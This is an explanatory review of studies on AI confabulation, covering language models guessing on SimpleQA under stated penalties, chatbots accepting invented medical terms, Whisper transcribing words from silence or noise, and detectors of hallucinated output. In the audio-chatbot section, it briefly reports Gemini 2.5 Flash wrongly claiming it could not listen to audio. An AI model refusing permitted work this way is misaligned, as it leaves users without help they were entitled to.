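For a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues used models' answers, not their internal workings, to test when the models guess and when they decline. In February 2026 they gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

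In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the others, it also explained the scoring, under which "I don't know" would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rules are equivalent to deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. When abstaining earned no credit, the prompt included an instruction to make a best guess. GPT-4.1 graded every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

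The table gives the results for the bare question, then two scores per 100 questions, with 1 point added for each right answer and 1 subtracted for each wrong one. The article reports only the scores. The shares of wrong and declined questions were calculated by subtraction and could be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
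|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and it helped Grok 4 the most. With one exception, the models also declined more often each time the threshold rose, as they should.

They still declined far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". At a penalty of 9, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The models do adjust to the penalty, but they overestimate how likely they are to be right. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which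 company's model is best.

A smaller experiment in the article tested GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess. Given only the question, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong and declined 1.5%. So without the instruction, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. If it kept those answers when told to guess, it got only about six of the 62 extra questions per hundred right, or 9%. This is better evidence that the model declines selectively than the earlier comparison with o4-mini. The instruction also reversed the ranking of the two models, since o4-mini got more right on the questions alone (20.6% to 16.0%) but fewer when both were told to guess (20.2% to 21.8%).

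Kalai and colleagues also tried having the model answer twice, compare the answers, and decline if they disagreed. On the bare questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. A user can do much the same by asking a question in two separate chats, although this won't catch an error that the model makes every time.

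The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the bare-question results are closer to ordinary use. Users can still add a line about the consequences of a mistake, and on this evidence it should help somewhat with short factual questions. But a user who writes "only answer if you are 90% sure" should not expect nine answers in ten to be right.

### Questions that contain a falsehood

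Every SimpleQA question has a true answer, but Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to questions that contain false information. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how they wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to leading models with and without a one-line caution.

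*AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (HealthDay, 2025) describes a test of six chatbots using 300 queries, each containing a fabricated medical term. The chatbots went along with the fabrication in 50% to 82% of cases. One chatbot described "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Other queries mentioned a blood test for "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". The 50% to 82% range doesn't measure how often chatbots confabulate when a question contains no fabrication.

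According to the account from Haiku, a disease nobody has heard of should trigger a refusal. Perhaps the familiar medicine in the rest of the case outweighs the one unfamiliar term, but that is a guess.

The cautionary line warned the model that the information might be inaccurate and told it to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, and that lowering the temperature had little effect. GPT-4o did best, falling from around 50% to under 25%. Eyal Klang, a senior author, said the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", which is true of GPT-4o, but the average fell by a third.

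Adding such a line is one of the few ways a user can influence the model directly, and it takes only a sentence. Even with it, the average chatbot still accepted more than two in five fabrications. The study also can't show whether the caution makes a model doubt real conditions, because a chatbot that questioned every term in every case would have scored perfectly. HealthDay also advises readers to avoid made-up terms, but this doesn't much help someone who has come across one and believes it is real.

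A larger experiment found that reminders had an effect of similar size on a different outcome. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. The experiment measured the choices models made when given prepared clinical instructions, not how often they invented content, so the result supports reminders in general more than it supports this one.

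A newer test shows that the measured rate of confabulation depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026, without web search. The newest model was Claude Opus 4.5. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real ones.

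Of the 500 replies, 89.8% contained something unsupported. Citations account for most of these, because a reply counted if it had even one reference that an automatic search of two databases could not confirm. Only 13.0% of replies contained what the researchers classed as a clinically consequential error, such as detailed advice about a treatment protocol that does not exist. The share of replies with anything unsupported ranged from 73% to 100% across models, but the share with a clinically consequential error varied only from 10% to 16%, too little to distinguish any two models.

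The 13.0% figure probably makes the models look better than they are. Under the scoring rules, a reply could almost never count as clinically consequential unless the question contained a fabrication, and only 225 of the 500 replies were to such questions. If all 65 consequential replies came from that group, the rate there was 29%. The rule for invented protocols also exempted any reply that contained a hedging phrase or was shorter than 500 characters, so it would have missed a short, confident invention.

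### Current rates and their denominators

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. It has results for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't change the score.

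Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. On a later version of its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the harder set with 67. Leaked questions probably don't explain the scores, because results on published and unpublished questions were nearly identical across 86 models.

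At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. It gets about 12% wrong (the 79% minus its net score) and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

The same page also ranks models by "hallucination rate". Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, while Fable 5.2 has a rate of roughly 57%. Fable 5.2's rate is high even though it answers only 12 questions in 100 wrongly, because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, whether it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. For Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21.

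The four models in the *Nature* experiment show how much the choice matters. These are their SimpleQA results again, with the wrong answers divided in three ways:

| Model | Share of all questions | Share of answers given | Share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 48% |

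Gemini 3 Pro got the most questions right and the fewest wrong, but it has the worst figure in the last column because it almost never declined a question it could not answer. The last column measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, so a model can do well on it by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier AA-Omniscience board, at 1%.

The middle column shows the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong, which is mostly what someone reading the answer wants to know. For Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, it is about 13%, or one answer in eight. The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard, so the figure for everyday questions should be lower.

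Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different reasoning settings. The two low-rate Gemini models therefore scored no higher than 64, and because they gave so few wrong answers, they can have got at most about two thirds of the questions right. On 100 such questions, a user who chose either of them over Fable 5.2 would get no more than about four wrong answers instead of 12, but also at least a dozen fewer right ones. Which model is preferable depends on how serious a mistake would be.

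### What web search changes

Few studies seem to have tested the same model on the same questions with and without web search, so it is hard to say how much difference search makes. Kalai and colleagues expect some questions to remain unanswerable even with search, such as those about birthdays that nobody has listed, and a model still has to decline or guess on these.

Search can also bring in falsehoods that the user did not plant. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine leading models, using more than a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. A search engine can return similar pages. A model that searches for "Casper-Lew Syndrome" should by now find news articles explaining that it doesn't exist, but most false claims have had no such coverage.

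## Laboratory tests of speech recognisers that write words nobody said

Non-speech audio is a simpler test than factual questions. Any word the recogniser writes is invented, so researchers need no reference transcript or grader.

Barański and colleagues took most of their 301,317 non-speech files from four public sound collections. They used the collections' labels to remove files that might contain speech, other human voices or singing, and dropped all music because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They added about 9,300 files of silence and artificial noise, each lasting from a tenth of a second to 30 seconds.

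Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth, and the ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Whisper also wrote "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" about 650 times. Nearly 40,000 texts appeared only once, and some were obscene or threatening.

Another common output, "transcript Emily Beynon", also suggests that these phrases come from video subtitles. Subtitlers may put a credit or a farewell over the closing music, which is right for subtitles but wrong for a transcript.

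The sound only loosely determines the words Whisper writes. In each of six categories of sound, including animals and background noise, it wrote something for 31% to 49% of clips. Some outputs relate to the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* lists "dog, dog, dog, dog" for barking and "the train is coming up" for a car horn, but also "i'm the best" for a rooster.

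Clip length matters more. Barański's group took 200 clips and cut or repeated them to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds, 27% at twenty and 62% at thirty. These clips were unusually prone to inventions, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages. It is unclear why Whisper invented text least often at ten seconds. Changing the length usually changed the text too, and at most 31% of the inventions matched what Whisper had written for the original clip.

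Noise can also cause inventions in recordings that contain speech. The same researchers took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed perfectly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected inventions in 0.3% of the files with one-second additions and 44.5% of those with 30-second additions. Silence was nearly as harmful as noise, so a long pause may be enough to cause an invention.

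### From one wrong word to a sentence

A decoder that writes one token at a time can begin with words the speaker said and continue with invented ones. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, showed this by skipping the last layers of Whisper's encoder, so that the decoder received partly processed audio. In one recording the speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe an agitating day. Given the output of layer 26 of 32, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." The words "Yes, I need" come from the recording, and the rest is a likely way to finish the sentence.

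Context can also make a recogniser get a clearly spoken word wrong. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences containing an unexpected word that sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a much larger language model, did so in 251. The researchers then replaced parts of the networks' internal activity with activity recorded from white noise. For 130 of Whisper's 153 errors, doing this somewhere in the encoder made Whisper write the word that was spoken. So the encoder, which is supposed to represent the sound, also contains information about which words make sense in context.

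Sometimes the decoder repeats a phrase over and over. About 9% of the inventions in the non-speech experiment contained such loops. Glazer and colleagues report that when a speaker says "hey" ten times, Whisper can write it hundreds of times. In 102 recordings prone to repetition, they reduced it by 78% by intervening on one of the 640 attention heads in Whisper's decoder, which are small units that select which earlier information to use.

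### Why the published rates disagree

Other groups have tested the same model on similar sounds and reported very different rates. For Whisper large-v3 on clips from FSD50K, one of the four collections, *Hallucination Space Projection* reports 21%, Aparin and colleagues report 74%, and Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports 90%.

Each group selected its own clips, but the groups probably differ more in what they counted. The 21% is the share of clips that still have text after the program discards everything with a no-speech probability above 0.6. (The paper gives the same figure for Whisper small, so it could be a copying error.) Aparin and colleagues follow Whisper's own rule, which keeps a clip if the model gives the words a high probability, even when the no-speech probability is also high. Zolkepli counts any clip for which the decoder writes a word. If a lone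 full stop also counts, Zolkepli's rate rises to 100%.

The highest figures matter for real products. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, does not offer Whisper's no-speech and confidence thresholds. Unless developers add their own protection, a product built on vLLM will have something close to the unfiltered rate.

### What audio chatbots claim to hear

Chatbots that accept sound have the same weakness, and a user's question can make it worse. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 192 clips of noise to eleven audio models and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" The question implies that there is a speaker, much as the fabricated medical terms in the chatbot studies implied that a disease existed.

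Ten of the eleven models answered correctly less than 9% of the time. For one clip, GPT-4o Audio produced a passage about a crisis in higher education and rising tuition. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." MiMo-Audio wrote "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal wrote "and subscribe for more videos!", so Whisper is not the only model that produces sign-offs from online videos.

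Qwen2-Audio's answer was that the speaker says "Kids are talking by the door." Glazer and colleagues had found the same sentence in the model's output when they passed it partly processed audio. The sentence appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever language the speaker used. They suspect that it comes from a dataset of emotional speech. If so, the model repeats a memorised training example when it gets no usable information from the audio.

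The accuracy scores are harder to interpret than these examples. Llama-Omni2 scored 99.9% on noise, but its sample answer was that it had no access to the recording, which would be equally "correct" for any clip. On questions about a speaker of the wrong sex, it scored 13%. Pengi answered "static", a fair description of noise, and still scored zero, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model invented speech.

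Models can also fail by refusing too readily. When asked whether two voices overlapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that it could not listen to audio files, and it got fewer than 10% of such questions right. Newer chatbots may do better on both counts, since the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier.

Some dedicated recognisers now use the same design as these chatbots, with an audio encoder attached to a ready-made language model. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built one and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text or audio contributes to the next word. For ordinary words, text had more weight in the early layers and audio had more in the later ones. For invented words, text had the most weight in every layer and audio had almost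 none. Attention weights don't prove what caused a word, but one would expect this pattern if the model had relied on learned language patterns instead of the audio.

A larger language model made fewer errors overall but invented more words. When Yan and colleagues replaced a model of 135 million parameters with one of 1.7 billion in a repaired version of their system, the word error rate fell from 6.6% to 4.7%, but their hallucination measure rose from 8.7% to 12.8%. They define that measure as invented words divided by reference words. This cannot be quite right, because their unrepaired system scores 52% on it, although all its inserted words total only 3.7% of the reference. The figures are still useful for comparing systems within the study.

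### Seven recognisers on difficult real speech

Most recordings that people want transcribed contain speech, where invented words are harder to count because a listener has to separate them from misheard ones. Barański and colleagues made this distinction for HALAS, using earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries.

They ran seven recognisers on 57,390 short segments of these calls, 119 hours in all, and ranked the segments by how much the transcripts differed from one another. The segments with the largest differences went to ten paid annotators. Two people marked the inventions in each segment, and a third settled disagreements. They excluded segments that had no speech, had several people talking at once or were mostly in another language. This left 3,611 segments, each with seven transcripts.

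| Recogniser | Clips with an invention | Share of its inventions in its ten commonest phrases | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 48% | 41.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 59% | 31.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 66% | 37.3% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 34% | 110.5% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 44% | 48.5% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 83% | 42.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 53% | 74.2% |

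On average, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions. "You", "thank you", "okay" and "good" were among the most frequent. All seven recognisers also invented "question" and "ahead", which fit calls where an operator tells analysts to go ahead with their questions. As far as the researchers know, none of the seven was trained on these recordings, so the surrounding speech or similar calls in the training data may have made those words likely.

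CrisperWhisper invented words in fewer clips than Whisper large-v3 but had a higher word error rate. Error rates overlapped heavily between clips with and without invented words, and some nearly correct transcripts contained invented words. A company that checks only its average error rate could miss them.

The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to classify each invention as minor, moderate or severe, where severe meant that it changed or contradicted the meaning. More than a quarter of the inventions were severe even for the three recognisers that mostly made minor additions (Whisper large-v3, CrisperWhisper and Parakeet), and more than 38% were severe for Whisper large-v2 and the two Canary models. GPT-4o mini classified each case five times and mostly gave the same answer, so its judgements were consistent, but human readers might not share them.

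### How common inventions are in ordinary recordings

The rates in HALAS are not everyday rates, as its developers warn. They wanted to find as many inventions as possible, so they chose clips on which recognisers disagreed. This probably also favoured very short clips, where one different word can make two transcripts disagree completely.

Whisper large-v3 had errors of this kind in 858 of the selected clips. If it had invented nothing in the other segments, the rate for the whole collection would be 858 out of 57,390, or 1.5%. This is a rough lower limit, and the true rate must be somewhat higher, though many of these inventions are a single "you" or "okay".

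Zolkepli used an automatic search to check transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several audio collections for two obvious signs of invention: the same token at least six times in a row, or words where a separate program detected no speech. These signs appeared in 0.39% of clips from the earnings calls, 2.94% from meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.01% from clean read speech. The rate was 54.7% for AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise. These figures leave out false phrases in the middle of real speech, so they are probably too low for the calls and meetings.

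The way researchers cut up the audio also affects the result. The rate was only 0.41% for podcasts and YouTube videos in another collection, GigaSpeech, because its clips contain just the stretches where people speak, without the pauses and music that cause recognisers to invent words. For recordings of conversation, about 1% is a reasonable working figure. The Careless Whisper audit found about the same share in recordings of people with and without a speech disorder.

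### Removing silence and stock phrases

The simplest protection is to keep non-speech audio away from the recogniser. A separate program called a voice activity detector identifies the parts of a recording that contain speech, and only those parts go to Whisper. Another option is to delete phrases Whisper is known to invent from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues compared both methods on speech with added noise.

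| Treatment | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC voice activity detector | 68.3% |
| Phrase list and removal of loops | 17.1% |
| Silero voice activity detector | 8.0% |
| Silero, phrase list and removal of loops | 6.5% |

The untreated rate exceeds 100% because Whisper inserted so many words. The Silero detector reduced the share of files with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%, while the WebRTC detector reduced it only to 12.5%.

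Deleting loops and listed phrases brought the rate of inventions to 0%, but that result is circular, because the researchers counted a file as containing an invention only if it had a loop or a listed phrase. A list also has to omit anything people often say. Theirs excluded "thank you", the most common invention, because deleting it everywhere would remove real thanks. A list works best on phrases that would be absurd in context, such as a subtitle credit in a doctor's notes.

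Phrase lists did much worse in a separate test. *Hallucination Space Projection* tested its own list, made from a small set of sounds, on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises. The share of clips with invented text fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A voice activity detector reduced the average share across three collections from 47% to 5% and rejected none of the clear speech tested.

That speech came from audiobooks, however, and a detector may have more trouble with a faint voice across a room. A detector also can't prevent the invented words in HALAS, since every clip there contains speech.

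### Changing the recogniser itself

Researchers have also tried to make Whisper less likely to write during silence by altering its internal activity. *Hallucination Space Projection* does this in the decoder. The researchers recorded the decoder's activity on non-speech clips that produced text and on others that Whisper correctly rejected. They paired the two groups, subtracted one set of activity from the other and found the few directions that accounted for most of the difference. While Whisper runs, the method removes the part of its activity that lies along those directions:

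h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the list of numbers describing the decoder's state at one layer, B holds the harmful directions, and α sets how much of them to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4), the harmful direction is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). In Whisper large-v3, where h has 1,280 numbers, the researchers removed four directions at layer 28.

This raises the no-speech probability for noise, so Whisper's filter rejects more of it, but the same happens to some real speech. A gated version therefore applies the change only when Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 5%.

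Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the encoder's activity into thousands of features, of which only 50 are active at a time. With a classifier, they found the ten features that best distinguished clips that caused invented text from clips that did not. They then shifted these features in the direction linked to less invention and converted the result back into ordinary encoder activity. Shifting the encoder's activity without the autoencoder reduced the rate of invented text only from 86.9% to 82.4%.

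The table gives results for Whisper large-v3. The studies used different sounds and ways of counting, so the change within each row is more meaningful than a comparison of final rates across rows.

| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate on clear English | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detector | 47% to 5% | 4.1% to 2.7% | Needs a separate program |
| Projection, gated | 47% to 4% | 4.1% to 6.2% | Rejects 2.9% of clear speech clips |
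| Projection, always on | 47% to 1% | 4.1% to 13.0% | Rejects 10.5% of clear speech clips |
| Feature steering at two layers | 87% to 27% | 2.1% to 3.7% | Character error rate on one Chinese test rises from 9% to 60% |
| Retraining selected attention heads (Calm-Whisper) | 96% to 16% | 2.1% to 2.2% | Needs further training |

On these results, a voice activity detector is the best first choice. Gated projection removes slightly more inventions, but it makes ordinary transcripts noticeably worse. A developer who tested steering only on English would have seen modest damage and missed the greater damage to Chinese. Aparin and colleagues think the damage to Chinese arises because their autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech, and passing the audio through it without steering already raised the error rate.

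Training a recogniser on audio without speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that its developers had adapted to Malay with training data that included large amounts of non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for the original large-v3. But it also recovered only 41% of the spoken test phrases, compared with 70% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which speech was repeated. The model had apparently become less likely to write anything, whether or not there was speech. Across the five models Zolkepli tested, those that wrote words for fewer non-speech sounds tended to miss more speech.

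Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model both on noise paired with an empty transcript and on synthetic recordings of the commonly invented phrases, so that it has examples of when to leave out "thank you for watching" and when to write it down. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 83% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of the voice-free recordings taken from real-world audio.

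The same work raises a concern about newer recognisers, which developers often train on Whisper transcripts after filtering out the words Whisper invented. Filtering makes the data cleaner, but it also removes examples that could have taught the new model to write nothing when nobody is speaking.

Yan and colleagues modified recognisers built on language models by adding CTC timing information and layers that attend only to the audio. Their hallucination measure fell from 52% to 8.7%, while the share of words transcribed correctly fell slightly, from 94.6% to 94.2%. Simply giving the audio more influence over word choice is riskier. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that this can steer the output away from an invention but also disrupt normal recognition and affect when the model stops. Its method uses the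 audio only to choose among words that the model already rates as likely.

### Reading the warning signs inside Whisper

If a recogniser can't avoid inventing words, a program might still flag them for someone to check. Whisper's own confidence measures are not good enough for this. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on three of these measures and tested it on HALAS. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 23.6%.

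A probe can do better by reading the activity inside the network. Glazer and colleagues trained probes to tell speech from non-speech, using 400 clips of each. From layers 10 to 28 of Whisper's decoder, they were right every time, although the non-speech clips had mostly been chosen because Whisper wrote coherent words for them. The information needed to reject these clips was evidently present but did not stop the output. (The two sets came from different collections, so the probes may have picked up differences in recording as well as speech.)

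Glazer and colleagues also report that a probe identified hallucinations with 93.4% accuracy. That test was fairly easy, because it compared error-free transcripts with the worst ones in the set, and the researchers did not check whether the bad transcripts contained inventions or mishearings. When the HALAS researchers applied the same method to difficult real speech, its precision was 57.8% and its recall 49.1%, so it missed about half the clips with inventions. Combining three layers raised recall to 58.5% and lowered precision to 53.9%.

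Jasiński and colleagues then gave a probe the activity for the whole sequence of tokens instead of just the last one. On the HALAS test clips, the probe found 66.7% of the inventions with a precision of 58.1%. Adding a classifier that looks at the text raised precision to 71.0%, with recall at 65.7%. This combination is impractical because the text classifier needs a correct transcript to compare with the output, and anyone who had one would not need the recogniser. Without a correct transcript, text-based classifiers and language-model judges did much worse than the probe, with F1 scores of 37.7% and 32.8%.

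Short inventions are hard for all the approaches to detect. The probe, the text classifier and a language model together missed 12% of the clips with inventions, and nearly all the missed clips contained a single added word such as "was" or "the".

### What happens when inventions are rare

The three-layer probe's precision of 53.9% applies only to the test's mix of clips. Ordinary recordings produce far fewer inventions, but the published figures are enough to calculate the probe's precision on them.

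The probe's recall, precision and accuracy imply that about 15% of the clips contain inventions and that the probe wrongly flags 8.7% of the others. With a recall of 58.5%, it flags an average of 58.5 out of every 100 clips with inventions and misses 41.5. With a precision of 53.9%, it also flags 50 clips without inventions, which brings its mistakes to 91.5. Its accuracy is 86.4%, so those mistakes are 13.6% of all its decisions, and the total is about 673 clips. The 50 false alarms therefore come from the 573 clips without inventions.

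If the same error rates held for 10,000 clips of which 1% contained an invention, the probe would flag 58 or 59 of the 100 clips with inventions. It would also flag 8.7% of the 9,900 clean clips, or about 864, so only about 6 in every 100 flags would be right.

| Share of clips with inventions | Correct flags per 100, three-layer probe | Correct flags per 100, probe combined with text classifier |
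|---|---|---|
| 15% (HALAS test) | 54 | 71 |
| 2.94% (Zolkepli's rate for meetings) | 17 | 29 |
| 1% | 6 | 12 |
| 0.39% (Zolkepli's rate for earnings calls) | 3 | 5 |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 85% of the time on the HALAS test, barely less often than the probe. If only 1% of cases were hallucinations, that program would be right 99% of the time and the probe only 91%.

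High precision can also be misleading. When the HALAS researchers tried the three-layer probe on speech with added noise, its precision rose to 81.6%, but only because more of the clips contained inventions. The same arithmetic shows that nearly half of the noisy clips did, and that the false-alarm rate was about 14%, which is worse than on HALAS.

These sums assume the probe makes errors at the same rate on ordinary speech. It may do better there, because HALAS consists of difficult clips and clear speech should cause fewer false alarms. But for half the flags to be right when 1% of clips contain inventions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.7% to about 0.6%.

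Even a detector with many false alarms can save a reviewer time. In the example with 10,000 clips, a reviewer who listened only to the 920 or so flagged clips would find 58 or 59 of the 100 inventions, compared with about nine in the same number of clips chosen at random. The detector is much less suitable for deleting text automatically, because roughly 15 of every 16 clips it flagged would contain no invention.

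## Tests of methods for detecting confabulated text

A detector of confabulated text scores each answer, or each claim in it, by how likely it is to be wrong or unsupported. Some detectors use the model that wrote the answer, either by running the question through it again or by reading its internal activity, as the Whisper probes did. Others compare the answer with a document or run it through a different model.

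Most of the studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but readers can't work out from it alone how many flags will be false alarms.

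### Asking the same question again

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect confabulations. The program samples ten answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. (Another language model judges the entailment.) It then computes the entropy of the groups:

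SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model is asked ten times for a chemist's birthplace, and five answers are Vienna, three are Graz and two are Linz. The entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. If all ten answers are Graz, the entropy is 0, whether or not Graz is right.

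Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit because they designed the method to catch only confabulations in their narrow sense, which are wrong answers that change between samples. A fuller version of the method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Simply counting how often each answer appeared worked about as well and needs only the text, so anyone can apply it to a closed chatbot.

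Long answers take more work to test because a regenerated sentence may cover a different topic from the original, such as a person's family instead of their job. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

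Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. Semantic entropy depends on grouping answers by meaning, and the grouping can be wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as confabulated.

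### Reading the model's internal activity

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, while a probe can work from a single answer. To train a probe, researchers collect answers marked right or wrong, record the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers passed between its layers) for each answer, and fit a small classifier to predict from those states whether the answer is right.

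The broadest recent comparison is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for six of the detectors across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
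| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Whether other samples contradict the answer | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups of samples by meaning | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| SAPLMA | Probe on hidden states | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |
| MIND | Probe on hidden states | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

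On questions, perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy for all four models. Semantic entropy did much worse than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a passage, which may explain some of the gap. No detector did well on summaries. Several other probes did worse than perplexity despite having access to hidden states.

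The best probes also had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained and tested them on separate parts of the same dataset, so the test questions resembled the training questions. Someone who installs a detector in a product can rarely train it on questions so similar to the ones users will ask.

### New subjects, languages and models

Evidence is mixed on how well probes work outside their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes had near-random performance outside their training distribution, even when moved between similar question-answering tasks. It found the same for more elaborate detectors, which had no clear advantage over simple linear probes. By contrast, *HACK* (2025) found that performance fell by less than 5% when probes were moved between prompt styles.

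*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) asked six models the same 772 questions in English and in Arabic. Every model's detector lost accuracy when trained on one language and tested on the other. Results varied when detectors were trained on one set of Arabic questions and tested on another. Each detector was trained on only about 600 answers, so more data might help.

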